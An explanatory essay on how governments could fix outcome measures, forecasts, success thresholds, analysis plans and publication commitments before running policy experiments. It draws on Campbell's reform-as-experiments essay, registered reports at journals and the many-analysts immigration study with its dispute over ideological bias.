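# Pre-Registering Predictions and Success Criteria for Public Policy Experiments

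## What it means to fix a policy test in advance

Preregistration means filing a time-stamped record of a study's questions and methods before anyone knows the results. It is best known in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration expects a company testing a new drug to finish and archive its statistical plan before comparing treated patients with the control group. Many economists and political scientists now do something similar for their field experiments. Some scientific journals go further and accept a paper, known as a registered report, based only on its question and method.

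Before a ministry starts a programme, such as a job-training scheme or a school reorganisation, it can write down what it will measure, what it expects to find and what result would count as success. This only makes sense if the ministry can separate the programme's effect from everything else that happened in the meantime. To do that, it needs a comparison group of people or places without the programme, which shows what would have happened anyway.

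A speeding crackdown in Connecticut illustrates the trouble with not fixing a test in advance. The state had a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff responded with unusually severe enforcement. The next year there were 284 deaths, and Ribicoff called the programme "definitely worthwhile". In *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1969) offered other possible explanations for the drop. The weather might have been drier in 1956, or more drivers might have worn seat belts. Governments also tend to act after an exceptionally bad year, and the next year is usually better whatever they do. Campbell then compared Connecticut with four similar states. Deaths fell there too between 1955 and 1956, but Connecticut's rate went on dropping faster than theirs until 1959. He concluded that the crackdown had done some good, but that part of the initial drop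 was an artefact.

A lottery makes a better comparison group than neighbouring states do. If chance decides who gets the programme, the two groups differ at the start only by luck, and a statistician can work out how much that luck is likely to affect the results.

### Five commitments

Before a programme starts, a government can settle the outcome measure, the forecast, the success threshold, the analysis plan and the publication commitment. Leaving any of these open lets officials adjust their account of the programme after they see the results.

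Whether a policy is judged a success depends on the outcome measure, which is hard to specify fully. In *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, the economist Benjamin Olken (2015) imagines an after-school tutoring scheme for disadvantaged teenagers. It might change test scores, attendance, dropout rates, juvenile delinquency or teenage pregnancy, and an agency that has not chosen among them can wait and announce whichever improved. Even "test scores" is too vague, since the plan also has to specify which test, which subjects, and whether the measure is the average score or the share of pupils who pass. Olken's rule of thumb is that two programmers, each working alone from the plan, should produce the same variable without asking a question. The method of record-keeping also has to stay the same. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, reported petty larceny rose sharply.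 Campbell attributes this to Wilson's reform of the bookkeeping, because the police had been leaving many complaints unrecorded.

A forecast is a prediction of the programme's measured effect, ideally with a range, made before the result comes in. Without one, any result can pass for what officials expected all along. Expectations can be far off. The Economic Research Forum, a network of economists working on the Middle East, reports that vocational training for the unemployed in Turkey was expected to raise employment by 24 percentage points, but raised it by three points in the short term and had no effect in the long term. Researchers can also score recorded forecasts against results to learn whose judgement to trust next time.

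The success threshold is the smallest effect for which the government will call the programme a success. If the government does not set one in advance, the programme's supporters can treat any effect above zero as vindication, and its critics can dismiss the same effect as trivial. The threshold should depend mainly on cost, because a programme that costs £500 a head can be worthwhile with a much smaller gain than one that costs £5,000.

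The analysis plan covers the choices made between raw data and published figure: which people to count, how to handle missing answers, which background factors to adjust for, and which subgroups to analyze separately. Campbell shows how much these choices can change a result in his ironic advice to officials who need a good one. He suggests comparing people who finished a training course with those who dropped out, since the finishers will be more determined and have steadier families even if the course is worthless. He also suggests excluding anyone who left because they found a job.

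A pre-analysis plan is the document that fixes a policy test in advance. *10 Things to Know About Pre-Analysis Plans*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on governance, calls for at least the full list of hypotheses, the way the researchers will measure each variable, and a time stamp that others can verify. Researchers may amend the plan if they file the changes openly, and they will sometimes have to because of events that no plan would have covered. Olken recalls a scholarship trial in Kenya from which several schools withdrew after lightning struck one of them and some people in the community blamed the organisation running the scheme.

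The last element is the publication commitment, a promise to release the results whatever they show. Without it, a disappointing report can go unpublished, along with the other four elements. Filing a plan does not force anyone to publish, and the American Economic Association's registry lets researchers keep a filed plan private. But agreeing on a plan with the agency does give evaluators some protection. Olken points out that researchers often work closely with the government or charity whose programme they are testing, and that an early agreement on method makes it harder for the partner to pressure them later.

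### A job-training pilot and its three verdicts

In an invented example, a ministry offers job training to a random half of unemployed applicants. Without the training, 40% of them would be in work a year later. The ministry has said it will call the pilot a success if training raises that share by at least 3 percentage points.

Three points is a small effect, but it is about what job programmes achieve. *The Iron Law of ALMPs* (active labour market policies), a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, states in its full title that if you offer a programme to 100 people, maybe two get jobs. VoxDev, a development economics site, reports a newer pooled analysis of trials with a higher average of 4 points, and weaker effects where governments ran the training on a large scale.

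Now suppose the pilot has 1,000 people in each group, and 41% of the trained group find work against 40% of the others. The estimated effect is +1 point. Its standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically throw the estimate off, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{1000} + \frac{0.41 \times 0.59}{1000}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out at that level of confidence, extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. It runs from about −3.3 to +5.3. A programme that keeps people out of work would fit that range, and so would one that beats the target comfortably. The pilot has settled nothing.

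With 10,000 people in each group, the same +1 point comes with an interval of about −0.4 to +2.4. Three points lies outside it, so the ministry can rule out success. Here is how the two sample sizes fare if the estimate is +1 and if it is +5:

| People per group | Estimated gain (points) | 95% interval | Verdict at a 3-point threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +1 | −3.3 to +5.3 | Inconclusive |
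| 10,000 | +1 | −0.4 to +2.4 | Failure |
| 1,000 | +5 | +0.7 to +9.3 | Inconclusive |
| 10,000 | +5 | +3.6 to +6.4 | Success |

Under the strict rule used in the last column, the pilot succeeds if the whole interval lies at or above 3, fails if the whole interval lies below 3, and is otherwise inconclusive. A ministry might prefer a more lenient rule, such as an estimate of at least 3 with an interval that excludes zero. The third row would then be a success, which is a good reason to write the rule down before seeing the data. A pilot that fails, like the one in the second row, may still have produced a small real gain, but not one as large as the ministry said it needed.

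A plan therefore needs three possible verdicts (success, failure and inconclusive) and a sample large enough to reach success or failure. If the plan omits the inconclusive verdict, opponents can call an inconclusive pilot a failure while supporters call it a promising start. Researchers can calculate the required sample beforehand. An estimate of +1 point excludes a 3-point gain only when the confidence interval extends less than 2 points to either side, which takes a little over 4,600 people per group. The interval narrows with the square root of the sample, so ten times as many people makes it only about 3.2 times narrower.

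Real trials quite often fail to show whether a programme worked. In *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019) collected 141 large randomised trials of school programmes, involving more than 1.2 million pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) in England had commissioned 82 of them, and the US government's centre for education evaluation, NCEE, the other 59. To compare results across different tests, they used standard deviation units (SD), which divide the change by the normal spread of the outcome across people. The average effect was 0.06 SD, which is a little under one point on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide, about five times the effect. Camilla Nevill's response for the EEF, *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, puts the share of uninformative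 estimates at 40%. These are small effects measured too imprecisely to show whether the programme worked.

### Why one outcome is safer than twenty

A ministry that worries about an inconclusive result may be tempted to measure more things. Suppose the training is useless and the evaluators test twenty separate outcomes, each at the usual 5% level, which accepts a 5% chance of declaring an effect where none exists. If the tests are independent, the chance that all twenty correctly show nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or 36%. So the chance of at least one false positive is

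$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

NCEE's *Guidelines for Multiple Testing in Impact Evaluations* (2008) puts the chance of at least one false positive at 23% for five independent tests and 92% for fifty. Half of false positives will point in the unwelcome direction, so an agency looking only for good news has about a 40% chance of finding a favourable one among twenty tests. Outcomes in a real programme are seldom independent (people who find work tend to earn more as well), which usually lowers the risk, but it remains far above 5%.

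One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of twenty outcomes has to reach 0.25%. This limits false positives but makes real effects harder to detect. In NCEE's simulations, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect on one outcome has only a 41% chance once it corrects for twenty. Another remedy, described in EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Multiple Comparisons*, is to combine the outcomes into one index and test only that. Researchers express each outcome in standard deviations of the comparison group, reverse signs where needed so that higher always means better, and average the results. Olken cautions that policymakers may struggle to act on a change in an index number.

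The simplest approach is to name one primary outcome and judge the programme by it. This conflicts with Campbell's advice to use many measures, some of them chosen by the political opposition, because he expected officials to start managing any single indicator instead of the problem behind it. A plan can do both if it uses the other measures to detect side effects and manipulation, but not to declare success when the programme misses its main target, even though this will sometimes be disappointing. If the tutoring scheme named test scores and only the dropout rate improved, Olken accepts that policymakers should trust the improvement much less than if the plan had named dropout.

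### Campbell's two administrators

The case for running reforms this way goes back to a 1969 essay by Campbell, who thought the main obstacle was political. Reformers promote a specific measure as though it were certain to work. Evidence that it failed would then harm them politically, so vague evaluation suits them. As Campbell puts it, "There is safety under the cloak of ignorance." He calls these people trapped administrators. Experimental administrators instead stake their reputation on the importance of the problem. They announce that they will try Policy A and move to Policy B if things have not significantly improved after five years. A failed trial does them little harm, because their job is to keep working on the problem until something works.

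Campbell wanted a moratorium on research that judged individual administrators, because officials under threat would sabotage the measurements. He also listed ways to make random allocation acceptable to the public, such as holding a lottery for a scarce benefit or introducing a national reform to different areas in random order. His formula fixes the deadline and the fallback in advance, but it contains no forecast or numerical threshold, so people could still disagree in year five about whether there had been "significant improvement".

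### A rule for every bill

A much later proposal fills in those numbers. In *Design policy to be testable*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, Yair Halberstadt describes a conversation with his father-in-law, an expert on legislation who was advising on a bill to promote integrated schooling in Northern Ireland. Halberstadt could imagine the policy backfiring, with Catholic and Protestant pupils forming separate cliques in the same classroom, and asked how anyone planned to test it. The answer, after a pause, was that one could perhaps look at recruitment to the IRA. He would like every bill to come with five items:

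1. a description of how the government will measure the bill's impact;
2. a probability distribution for that impact;
3. a level at which its sponsors would consider it a success, and another at which they would consider it a failure;
4. a description of how the government will measure how bad things would be without the bill;
5. a probability distribution for that as well.

The fifth item is easy to overlook, but it matters. Suppose the ministry in the job-training example forecasts 43% employment with training and 40% without, and then a recession brings 36% and 33%. The programme seems to have failed badly if the result is compared only with the 43% forecast, but comparing it with both forecasts shows that training delivered the predicted three-point gain and the ministry misjudged the economy. However, Halberstadt's list doesn't include an analysis plan or a commitment to publish, so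 a sponsor could supply all five items and still pick the most flattering comparison afterwards, or never release one.

Forum readers mostly objected that politicians would never agree, because a test with stated criteria gives opponents a way to attack them and politicians want to avoid blame. One reader answered that politicians also want credit, and was told that fear of blame is stronger. Another noted that the British system already produces impact assessments for much secondary legislation, though their quality is very uneven, and that the Westminster Parliament does not insist on them for bills. Campbell also identified fear of blame as the obstacle. His remedy was a Policy B that the sponsor has endorsed from the start. The five items do not include this, and adding it would probably reduce the fear of blame more than any refinement of the forecasts.

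There is some evidence on whether voters would punish politicians who run experiments. In *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, Dur, Non and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,114 Dutch voters. If a party they favoured wanted many more policy experiments, 60% thought this would be good or very good, and only 15% thought it would be bad or very bad. The researchers then surveyed 126 politicians, telling a random half about these findings before asking for their views. Learning this made politicians who had underestimated voters' enthusiasm more favourable to experiments. However, the politicians were a self-selected group that leaned left, and they were only stating opinions. Voters were also asked about running experiments, not about forgiving a minister whose flagship scheme had just missed its published target.

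Halberstadt's 2026 follow-up, *Policy changes should be rolled out gradually*, proposes that an oversight committee, rather than a policy's sponsors, set the length of the test and the standard for success. The committee would apply the law to randomly chosen districts or schools, then roll it back, apply it nationwide, or extend the test if the result was inconclusive. He judged that three of ten recent British acts would suit this approach perfectly and that five more would suit it with added complexity or an imperfect test. He doubts that it will happen, because a law that covers only a few districts is easy for the next government to scrap and governments want results before the next election. Campbell's five-year trial, for example, would last longer than an American presidential term.

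## Registered reports in scientific journals

Scientific journals already have something close to the oversight committee that Halberstadt wants for new laws. Before anyone has a result, outside reviewers judge a registered report's question and method, and the journal promises to publish the study. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested that reviewers assess studies on their procedures alone, and from 1976 to 1992 a small journal, the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, accepted some of its papers that way. The modern format began at the neuroscience journal *Cortex* in 2013. More than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a 2025 guide for neuropsychologists.

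Ordinary journals decide whether to publish a study after seeing its results, and they tend to prefer clear, positive ones. A researcher whose careful study finds no effect has a reason to try other analyses until one gives a positive result, or to leave the study unpublished. A ministry with a disappointing pilot has much the same incentives.

### From Stage 1 to Stage 2

Peer Community In (PCI) Registered Reports is a free service that reviews registered reports outside any journal. Researchers called recommenders act as editors. A group of participating journals has agreed to publish any paper the service approves, without further scientific review, as long as it meets their formal requirements.

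Authors first submit a Stage 1 manuscript, with an introduction and a method but no results. Reviewers ask whether the question is justified and answerable, whether any hypotheses are plausible, and whether the method is sound and the sample large enough. The method must be described in enough detail that someone else could repeat the study and the authors could not quietly make new choices later. Reviewers ignore how important or novel the question is. Authors who only want to measure something don't need a hypothesis.

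Where possible, authors also plan checks that will show whether the data can answer the question, whatever the answer is. The example in the rules is a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to search for signs of life on Earth. If the instruments had found none here, nobody could have trusted them to detect life elsewhere. In the job-training pilot, an equivalent check would be whether the people who won places turned up for the course.

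Authors who test hypotheses must fill in a table that links each question to its sample, its statistical test and the conclusion they will draw from each possible result. The ministry would use this table to write down its three verdicts. Authors must also base the sample size on the lowest available or meaningful estimate of the effect, because published estimates tend to be too high. Planning for a smaller effect can be expensive. The ministry would need about 2,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in employment from 40% to 44%, and about 9,500 to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 42%.

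Some studies use data that already exist, and the service grades these by how much the authors could know:

| Level | What the authors know at Stage 1 |
|---|---|
| 6 | The data do not exist yet |
| 5 | The data exist, and the authors can prove they have had no access |
| 4 | The data exist, and the authors certify that they have had no access |
| 3 | The authors have access but certify that they have not looked |
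| 2 | The authors have seen some of the data but not the key variables |
| 1 | The authors have seen key variables but have not run the planned analyses |

At levels 1 and 2, authors usually need extra protection, such as a stricter significance threshold or an analyst who does not know which group is which. Anyone who already knows the answer is ineligible. Government evaluations would often rank near the bottom of this table, because governments tend to commission them after a programme has started and from records that officials have already seen.

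The first round of review usually takes four to eight weeks. If the recommender is satisfied, often after revisions, the authors receive in-principle acceptance. Unlike ordinary preregistration, this means that approval of the final paper depends on whether the authors follow the plan and draw conclusions the evidence supports, not on what the study finds. PCI Registered Reports then files the approved manuscript, unchanged, on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research. The authors can keep it private for up to four years, but they do not control the filed copy.

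The authors then run the study. If something goes wrong, they have to consult the recommender before they finish collecting data, and the recommender considers whether the proposed change would give them more room to report selectively. If the change is small and necessary, the acceptance stands, and the authors report in the final paper what changed, when and why. If the change is substantial, they have to return to Stage 1. Under the rules, any deviation, however minor it seems, could lead to rejection.

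At Stage 2 the reviewers see the finished paper, but they cannot reopen the question or the method. They check that the data passed the planned quality checks, that the researchers followed the procedure, and that the conclusions are justified. The introduction and hypotheses must stay the same, and every edit to the approved text must appear as a tracked change. These checks matter because registration alone does not ensure that researchers follow their plans. *Null and Noteworthy*, The Transmitter's neuroscience research newsletter, reports an analysis of 92 preregistered studies that led to published papers, of which only 15 had fully kept to their registration.

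Authors must report every planned analysis unless it turns out to be badly flawed and the authors, reviewers and recommender all agree to drop it. The paper must then explain the omission. Authors may add unplanned analyses if they justify them and put them under a separate heading such as "Exploratory analyses". If the evaluators of the job-training pilot noticed that the course had worked much better for people over 50, they could report this but could not base their whole conclusion on it.

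Authors can also withdraw at any time, for any reason, but the service then marks the approved plan as withdrawn, publishes the reason and makes the protocol public. Authors cannot withdraw one disappointing study from a set and publish the others, unless the service approved them from the start as separate papers. If they miss the agreed deadline by six months and stop answering messages, the service treats the paper as withdrawn.

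### What the format has changed

The clearest difference between registered reports and ordinary papers is how often the results support the hypothesis. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared all 71 registered reports they counted in psychology up to November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis in the paper was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

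The main weakness of this comparison is that authors choose the format. A promise to publish is worth most to someone who expects a null result, so researchers may send their doubtful hypotheses to registered reports and keep the safe ones for ordinary journals. Some arithmetic gives an idea of how much this could explain. Suppose studies detect a true effect 80% of the time, a common target, and report a false one 5% of the time. If a share *T* of the hypotheses is true, then

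$$\text{share supported} = 0.80 \times T + 0.05 \times (1 - T).$$

The 44% in registered reports is consistent with about half of the hypotheses being true. If ordinary papers tested much safer hypotheses, 90% of them true, the formula would give about 73%, still far below 96%. Even if every hypothesis were true, it would give only 80%. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would have to be right almost every time and run studies that almost never miss a real effect. Self-selection may therefore account for a good part of the gap, but not all of it.

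Some unusual supporting evidence comes from the parapsychology journal, which published tests for effects that most scientists think do not exist. Wiseman and colleagues (2019), in *Registered reports*, counted 66 significant results among 232 tests (28.4%) in its ordinary papers and 11 among 131 (8.4%) in its registered reports. If extrasensory perception does not exist, about 5% of the tests should still come out significant by chance, and the confidence interval for the registered reports, 4.0% to 16.8%, includes that figure. The hypotheses in the registered reports were probably no worse than those in the ordinary papers, since all the researchers were looking for much the same thing.

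A later thesis, O'Mahony's *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (2023), matched papers more closely by pairing each of 170 registered reports, mostly in psychology and health, with two ordinary papers. The registered reports again supported fewer hypotheses, and their authors shared data and materials more often. In an extra sample of 12 papers of each type, O'Mahony found signs in the ordinary papers, but not in the registered reports, that some researchers had invented hypotheses after seeing the results. O'Mahony leaves open whether the format caused these differences.

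Bottesini, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports*, tested whether registered reports are better than other papers. They had 353 researchers each review one registered report and one comparison paper, drawn from 29 registered reports and 57 others. Half of the comparison papers had the same lead author as a registered report, and half covered a similar topic in the same journal at about the same time. According to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), reviewers rated registered reports higher on average on all 19 criteria. The gap was large for the rigour of the method and the analysis, and slight for novelty. Using the same lead authors is a sensible precaution because careful researchers choosing the format then can't explain the whole gap, but a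 careful researcher may still save their best-designed project for a registered report.

Recent work gives more reason for caution about registered reports. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a 2026 study of sports science, covers 2,006 articles, of which only 10% were preregistered. Of the 1,206 articles with a hypothesis, 55.5% reported support for it, far below the 96% in the earlier study, although the two studies may have counted support differently. If the ordinary literature in some fields already contains plenty of null results, registered reports have less to correct there. Experimental evidence is also scarce. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a 2025 review of attempts to make research more reliable, found 105 studies, of which five were randomised experiments. *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek and colleagues, 2022) sets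 out a plan for a randomised trial of registered reports, which would remove the problem of self-selection.

### Field trials at the *Journal of Development Economics*

Most registered reports describe laboratory work, which differs greatly from a job-training scheme or a school reorganisation. The *Journal of Development Economics* (JDE) is a closer comparison because its authors often run randomised trials of real programmes in poor countries. In March 2018 it began a pilot of the format, called pre-results review, with help from the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences (BITSS). In the launch announcement, BITSS's *Registered Reports*, the journal's editors asked whether the complications of fieldwork would make it impossible for authors to carry out their plans.

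*Pre-Results Review at the Journal of Development Economics* (Foster, Karlan and colleagues, July 2019) is the editors' report on roughly the first year. They had received 46 proposals and accepted five of the 30 they had decided on, or about 17%, against 6–8% for ordinary submissions. Decisions took 70 days on average, slightly less than for ordinary papers, but the five accepted proposals took 136 days including revisions. *No System Is Perfect* (Bloomfield, Rennekamp and Steenhoven, 2018) reports that in an earlier, similar exercise an accounting journal accepted eight of 71 proposals, or about 11%, all after at least two rounds of revision.

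Referees at the JDE found it hard to judge a paper without its tables of results. The editors thought referees should do without the tables, which they called almost a crutch. BITSS staff interviewed 12 authors who had received a decision, and nearly all said that the process had improved their project. They may have been polite, because BITSS had helped to run the pilot. But the claim is plausible, because authors can still fix a bad survey question if a referee spots it before the survey.

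The editors advise authors to submit at least three months before they collect the main outcome data, and ideally six months to a year before. They welcome baseline data, collected before the programme starts, in the submission because these show how much the outcomes vary and so how large the sample has to be. Several proposals failed because the sample was too small to detect an effect worth knowing about, or because the authors had not described the analysis in enough detail. A proposal from a ministry that commissions its evaluation a few weeks before launch would probably fail for the same reasons.

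The JDE is more lenient than PCI Registered Reports about changes of plan, because governments change policy mid-trial and people move away between surveys, problems that laboratory psychologists rarely face. The editors said they would give authors the benefit of the doubt as long as they reported every deviation. An author who changes the primary hypothesis can withdraw the work and resubmit it as an ordinary paper without penalty. The editors also agreed to hide some details of one accepted design until the fieldwork was over, because participants who read it might have behaved differently. Publishing a plan early can spoil a policy test in the same way if schools or job centres learn exactly which number they will be judged by.

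In July 2019 the editors had not yet received a finished paper, so their report covers how the journal chose proposals but not how it handled awkward results. They had hoped that guaranteed publication would encourage riskier projects, but their impression was that it had not yet done so. This is weak evidence against the idea that researchers use the format for doubtful hypotheses, at least in development economics. The journal made the track permanent anyway. *Experimental Economics* followed with a special set of papers. Its editorial, *Editorial symposium pre results review* (Fischbacher and Wolff, 2023), gives the basic reason for doing so, which is that authors now have an incentive to write up experiments that find nothing.

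### Is preregistration redundant?

Some psychologists think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. *Preregistration is redundant, at best*, a paper circulated in 2019 by Aba Szollosi and six co-authors, argues that a strong theory dictates which comparisons a researcher has to make, which leaves little room to fish for a flattering result. In its view, statistical problems such as the one with twenty outcomes arise only when researchers choose hypotheses more or less at random. Researchers with a weak theory do have that problem, the paper argues, but registering the theory in advance doesn't make it any stronger.

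In a published reply, BETA, the Australian government's behavioural economics unit, accepts that psychology needs better theories, that a weak theory remains weak after a transparent test, and that a strong one leaves less room for reinterpretation. BETA rejects the conclusion because hardly any theory is strong enough to settle every choice in an analysis, such as what to do with extreme values. Even when a theory is good, a well-meaning researcher can drift towards the choices that favour it. Registration also leaves a record of studies that would otherwise disappear. Until psychologists have stronger theories, they need some way to limit the flexibility of the ones they have.

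BETA adds that the case for preregistration may be stronger in policy evaluation, where the question is whether a programme met its objectives. This seems right. Economic theory may predict that job training helps people find work, but the ministry must still decide whether to measure employment after six months or twelve, and whether to count part-time jobs.

The objection has some force when it comes to choosing what to test. In *Pre-results review*, the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that a journal that accepted papers on method alone would have to take every well-designed test of spoon-bending or perpetual motion. He would also require either a theory or strong earlier evidence. The *Journal of Consumer Research* deals with this by asking authors to show that the paper will be worth publishing however the results turn out. According to JCR (2026), this is easiest when competing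 theories disagree, when an effect could plausibly go either way, or when people need a precise estimate of its size. Speculative questions do not suit the format. Most government programmes would qualify on the last ground, because someone has to decide whether to keep funding them. But a plan cannot fix a badly conceived programme, and a ministry could still waste a lot of money testing one rigorously.

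### Who would play each part in government?

The authors would be the evaluators and the officials who run the programme. The officials know what the programme is for and what it costs, so they should supply the forecast and the success threshold. The evaluators would write the analysis plan. Reviewers would not be hard to find among academics and people who have run similar schemes and know how they go wrong. Campbell suggested that the political opposition should choose some of the measures, which is a good reason to include a reviewer from that side.

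Finding an editor is harder, because an editor needs the power to refuse. Researchers accept a journal's demands because they want to publish there, but a ministry can launch a programme without anyone's in-principle acceptance. Funding can provide that power, and some research funders already use it this way. PCI Registered Reports offers partnerships in which the funder awards a grant at the same time as the service accepts the plan, and Cancer Research UK has a similar arrangement with the journal *Nicotine and Tobacco Research*. *Reforming research funding* (2025) proposes that all studies become eligible for funding only after a journal has accepted their plans. In government, a finance ministry could release the budget for a pilot once outside reviewers had approved the plan. The ministry would not be a neutral editor, though, since it could stop paying for a programme that failed.

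The hardest part of adapting registered reports to government is deciding who should promise to publish the results. A journal controls its own pages and has little at stake in whether a hypothesis is true, but a minister may have a great deal at stake, and the ministry often holds both the data and the report. If the ministry makes the promise, the people most likely to regret the results also decide whether to publish them. Some governments have created evaluation units with publication rules for this reason.

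A journal cannot solve this alone, because in-principle acceptance obliges it to publish but does not oblige the authors to submit, and the JDE lets authors take the finished paper elsewhere. The rule on withdrawals may be more useful to copy. An independent registry could hold the ministry's plan and publish it if officials cancelled the evaluation, or missed the deadline and stopped replying. Voters would then at least know that a test had been planned and what it was supposed to measure. For voters to see the results as well, the evaluators would need a contract that gives them their own copy of the data and the right to publish without the ministry's consent.

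## One immigration dataset, 71 research teams, and the evaluator's prior views

An evaluator who holds the data and has the right to publish can still lean towards one answer because of prior commitments, meaning the beliefs, policy preferences or institutional stakes they had before seeing the evidence. An economist who has spent twenty years arguing for job training and a colleague who thinks such schemes waste money might report different effects from the same employment records.

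The closest thing to a test of this began in 2018, when the social scientists Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke invited other researchers to examine the claim that immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. All the teams received data from the same international survey, which asked people in 31 mostly rich countries whether the government should be responsible for six things, such as health care for the sick or a job for everyone who wants one. The survey ran up to five times between 1985 and 2016. The organisers added yearly figures on immigration, both as a stock (immigrants' share of the population) and as a flow (the net change).

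Before working with the data, each researcher said on a seven-point scale whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed. Teams of up to three people then reproduced a well-known study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan that had found no effect. Next, each team designed what it considered the best test of the claim and submitted an analysis plan before running the test. The organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

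Seventy-three teams finished. One decided that the data could not test the claim, and another's models produced no numbers. The remaining 71 teams, with 158 researchers, reported 1,253 statistical models, each estimating how support for the welfare state changes with immigration. A little over half of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative, and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for immigrant stock and flow, for a total of 89. Teams rejected the claim in 54 of these conclusions, supported it in 23, and said the data could not settle the matter in 12.

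To explain the spread, the organisers recorded 107 features that several teams had in common, such as the countries they included, the type of model and the researchers' expertise and attitudes. The design choices explained 2.6% of the variation in the estimates, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%. About 95% remained unexplained. Breznau and his colleagues concluded that most of the disagreement came from small decisions that researchers hardly notice making, and that neither incompetence nor bias accounted for it.

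Filing a plan first did not make the teams agree, because each team still chose its own method. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), many teams' plans also left out details that reviewers would have needed to judge the models the teams later ran. Plans with such gaps would fail Olken's two-programmer test.

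Some of the spread came from the breadth of the question. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that the teams were testing several hypotheses, since they could combine six measures of public support with at least two measures of immigration. Immigration might, for example, reduce support for public housing without affecting support for pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points seem right. A ministry would remove this part of the disagreement by naming one outcome measure in advance.

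### Did the teams' politics matter?

Four years later, one of the organisers changed his mind about bias. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the same 1,253 models and grouped the teams by their answers to the immigration question. They counted a team as pro-immigration if more than half of its members had chosen one of the two most liberal answers, and as anti-immigration if at least one member had given a strongly restrictive answer. This gave 31 pro-immigration teams, 31 moderate teams and nine anti-immigration teams.

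On average, the pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.085 higher than those of the anti-immigration teams, with a standard error of 0.031. Borjas and Breznau interpret this gap as 8.5 percentage points of public support for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. The 2022 paper describes the same estimates in standard deviation units, so that interpretation is doubtful. The gap is still large compared with the overall spread of results, equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates.

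Borjas and Breznau think the 2022 analysis missed this because it compared teams while holding their choice of model constant. If politics affects the results through the choice of model, that comparison hides the effect. It is like testing whether job training raises incomes by comparing only trainees and non-trainees who have the same job.

To show how teams' views could affect their estimates through the choice of model, the analysis covered five decisions: whether to combine the six survey questions into one score, whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow, whether to use a multilevel model that allows for differences between countries and years, whether to include every country, and whether to include the 2016 survey. Each combination's score was the average estimate of all the models that used it. The gap between the two camps on this measure was 0.058, or 68% of the full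 gap. The 68% is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the averages simply repeat one camp's own results. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

The gap also depends heavily on which other differences between teams the analysis allows for:

| Held constant | Gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams | Standard error |
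|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Academic discipline | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Discipline, skills and experience | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Discipline, skills, experience and team size | 0.085 | 0.031 |

Without controls, the gap is not statistically significant, but it doubles when the analysis compares only teams from similar disciplines. There can be a good reason for this change. If researchers in some discipline tend to favour immigration and also tend to learn methods that give low estimates, a simple comparison of all teams would mix the effects of politics and training, which could cancel out. The effect of politics would then appear only when teams from similar disciplines are compared. Borjas and Breznau offer roughly this defence, saying that training may shape both a researcher's methods and their politics.

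### The dispute over four teams

In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026), the German sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reproduce these numbers but reject the conclusion, which they trace to three modelling decisions. They call the first a coding error. Comparing teams within a discipline requires at least two teams in that discipline, but Borjas and Breznau had divided mixed teams into such fine categories that some teams had a category to themselves. Four teams, with 80 estimates that contradicted the ideology hypothesis, therefore had no influence on the result. When Auspurg and Brüderl included them, the gap was no longer significant. The other two decisions were how to construct the outcome and how to weight the estimates. Borjas and Breznau had departed from the 2022 paper on both, and returning to its methods also made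 the effect indistinguishable from zero.

*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a Substack post about the dispute, quotes more of Auspurg and Brüderl's argument. They write that when a link is close to zero until researchers add a control, the cause is often a badly specified model, so researchers should justify the control from theory. In their view, Borjas and Breznau never explained why discipline should have been hiding the effect. Auspurg and Brüderl also ran 84 versions of the analysis, and ideology made no significant difference in 81. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two similar ones.

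Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that the claim of a coding error is "simply false", that they had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample, and that nothing in the comment requires a correction. In another version of the reply (Breznau and Borjas, 2026), they add that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found problems in every one, which they say suggests that Auspurg and Brüderl have a bias of their own. This might be true, although people who check studies for a living probably pick the ones they already doubt. Such a bias would not affect whether four teams dropped out of the comparison.

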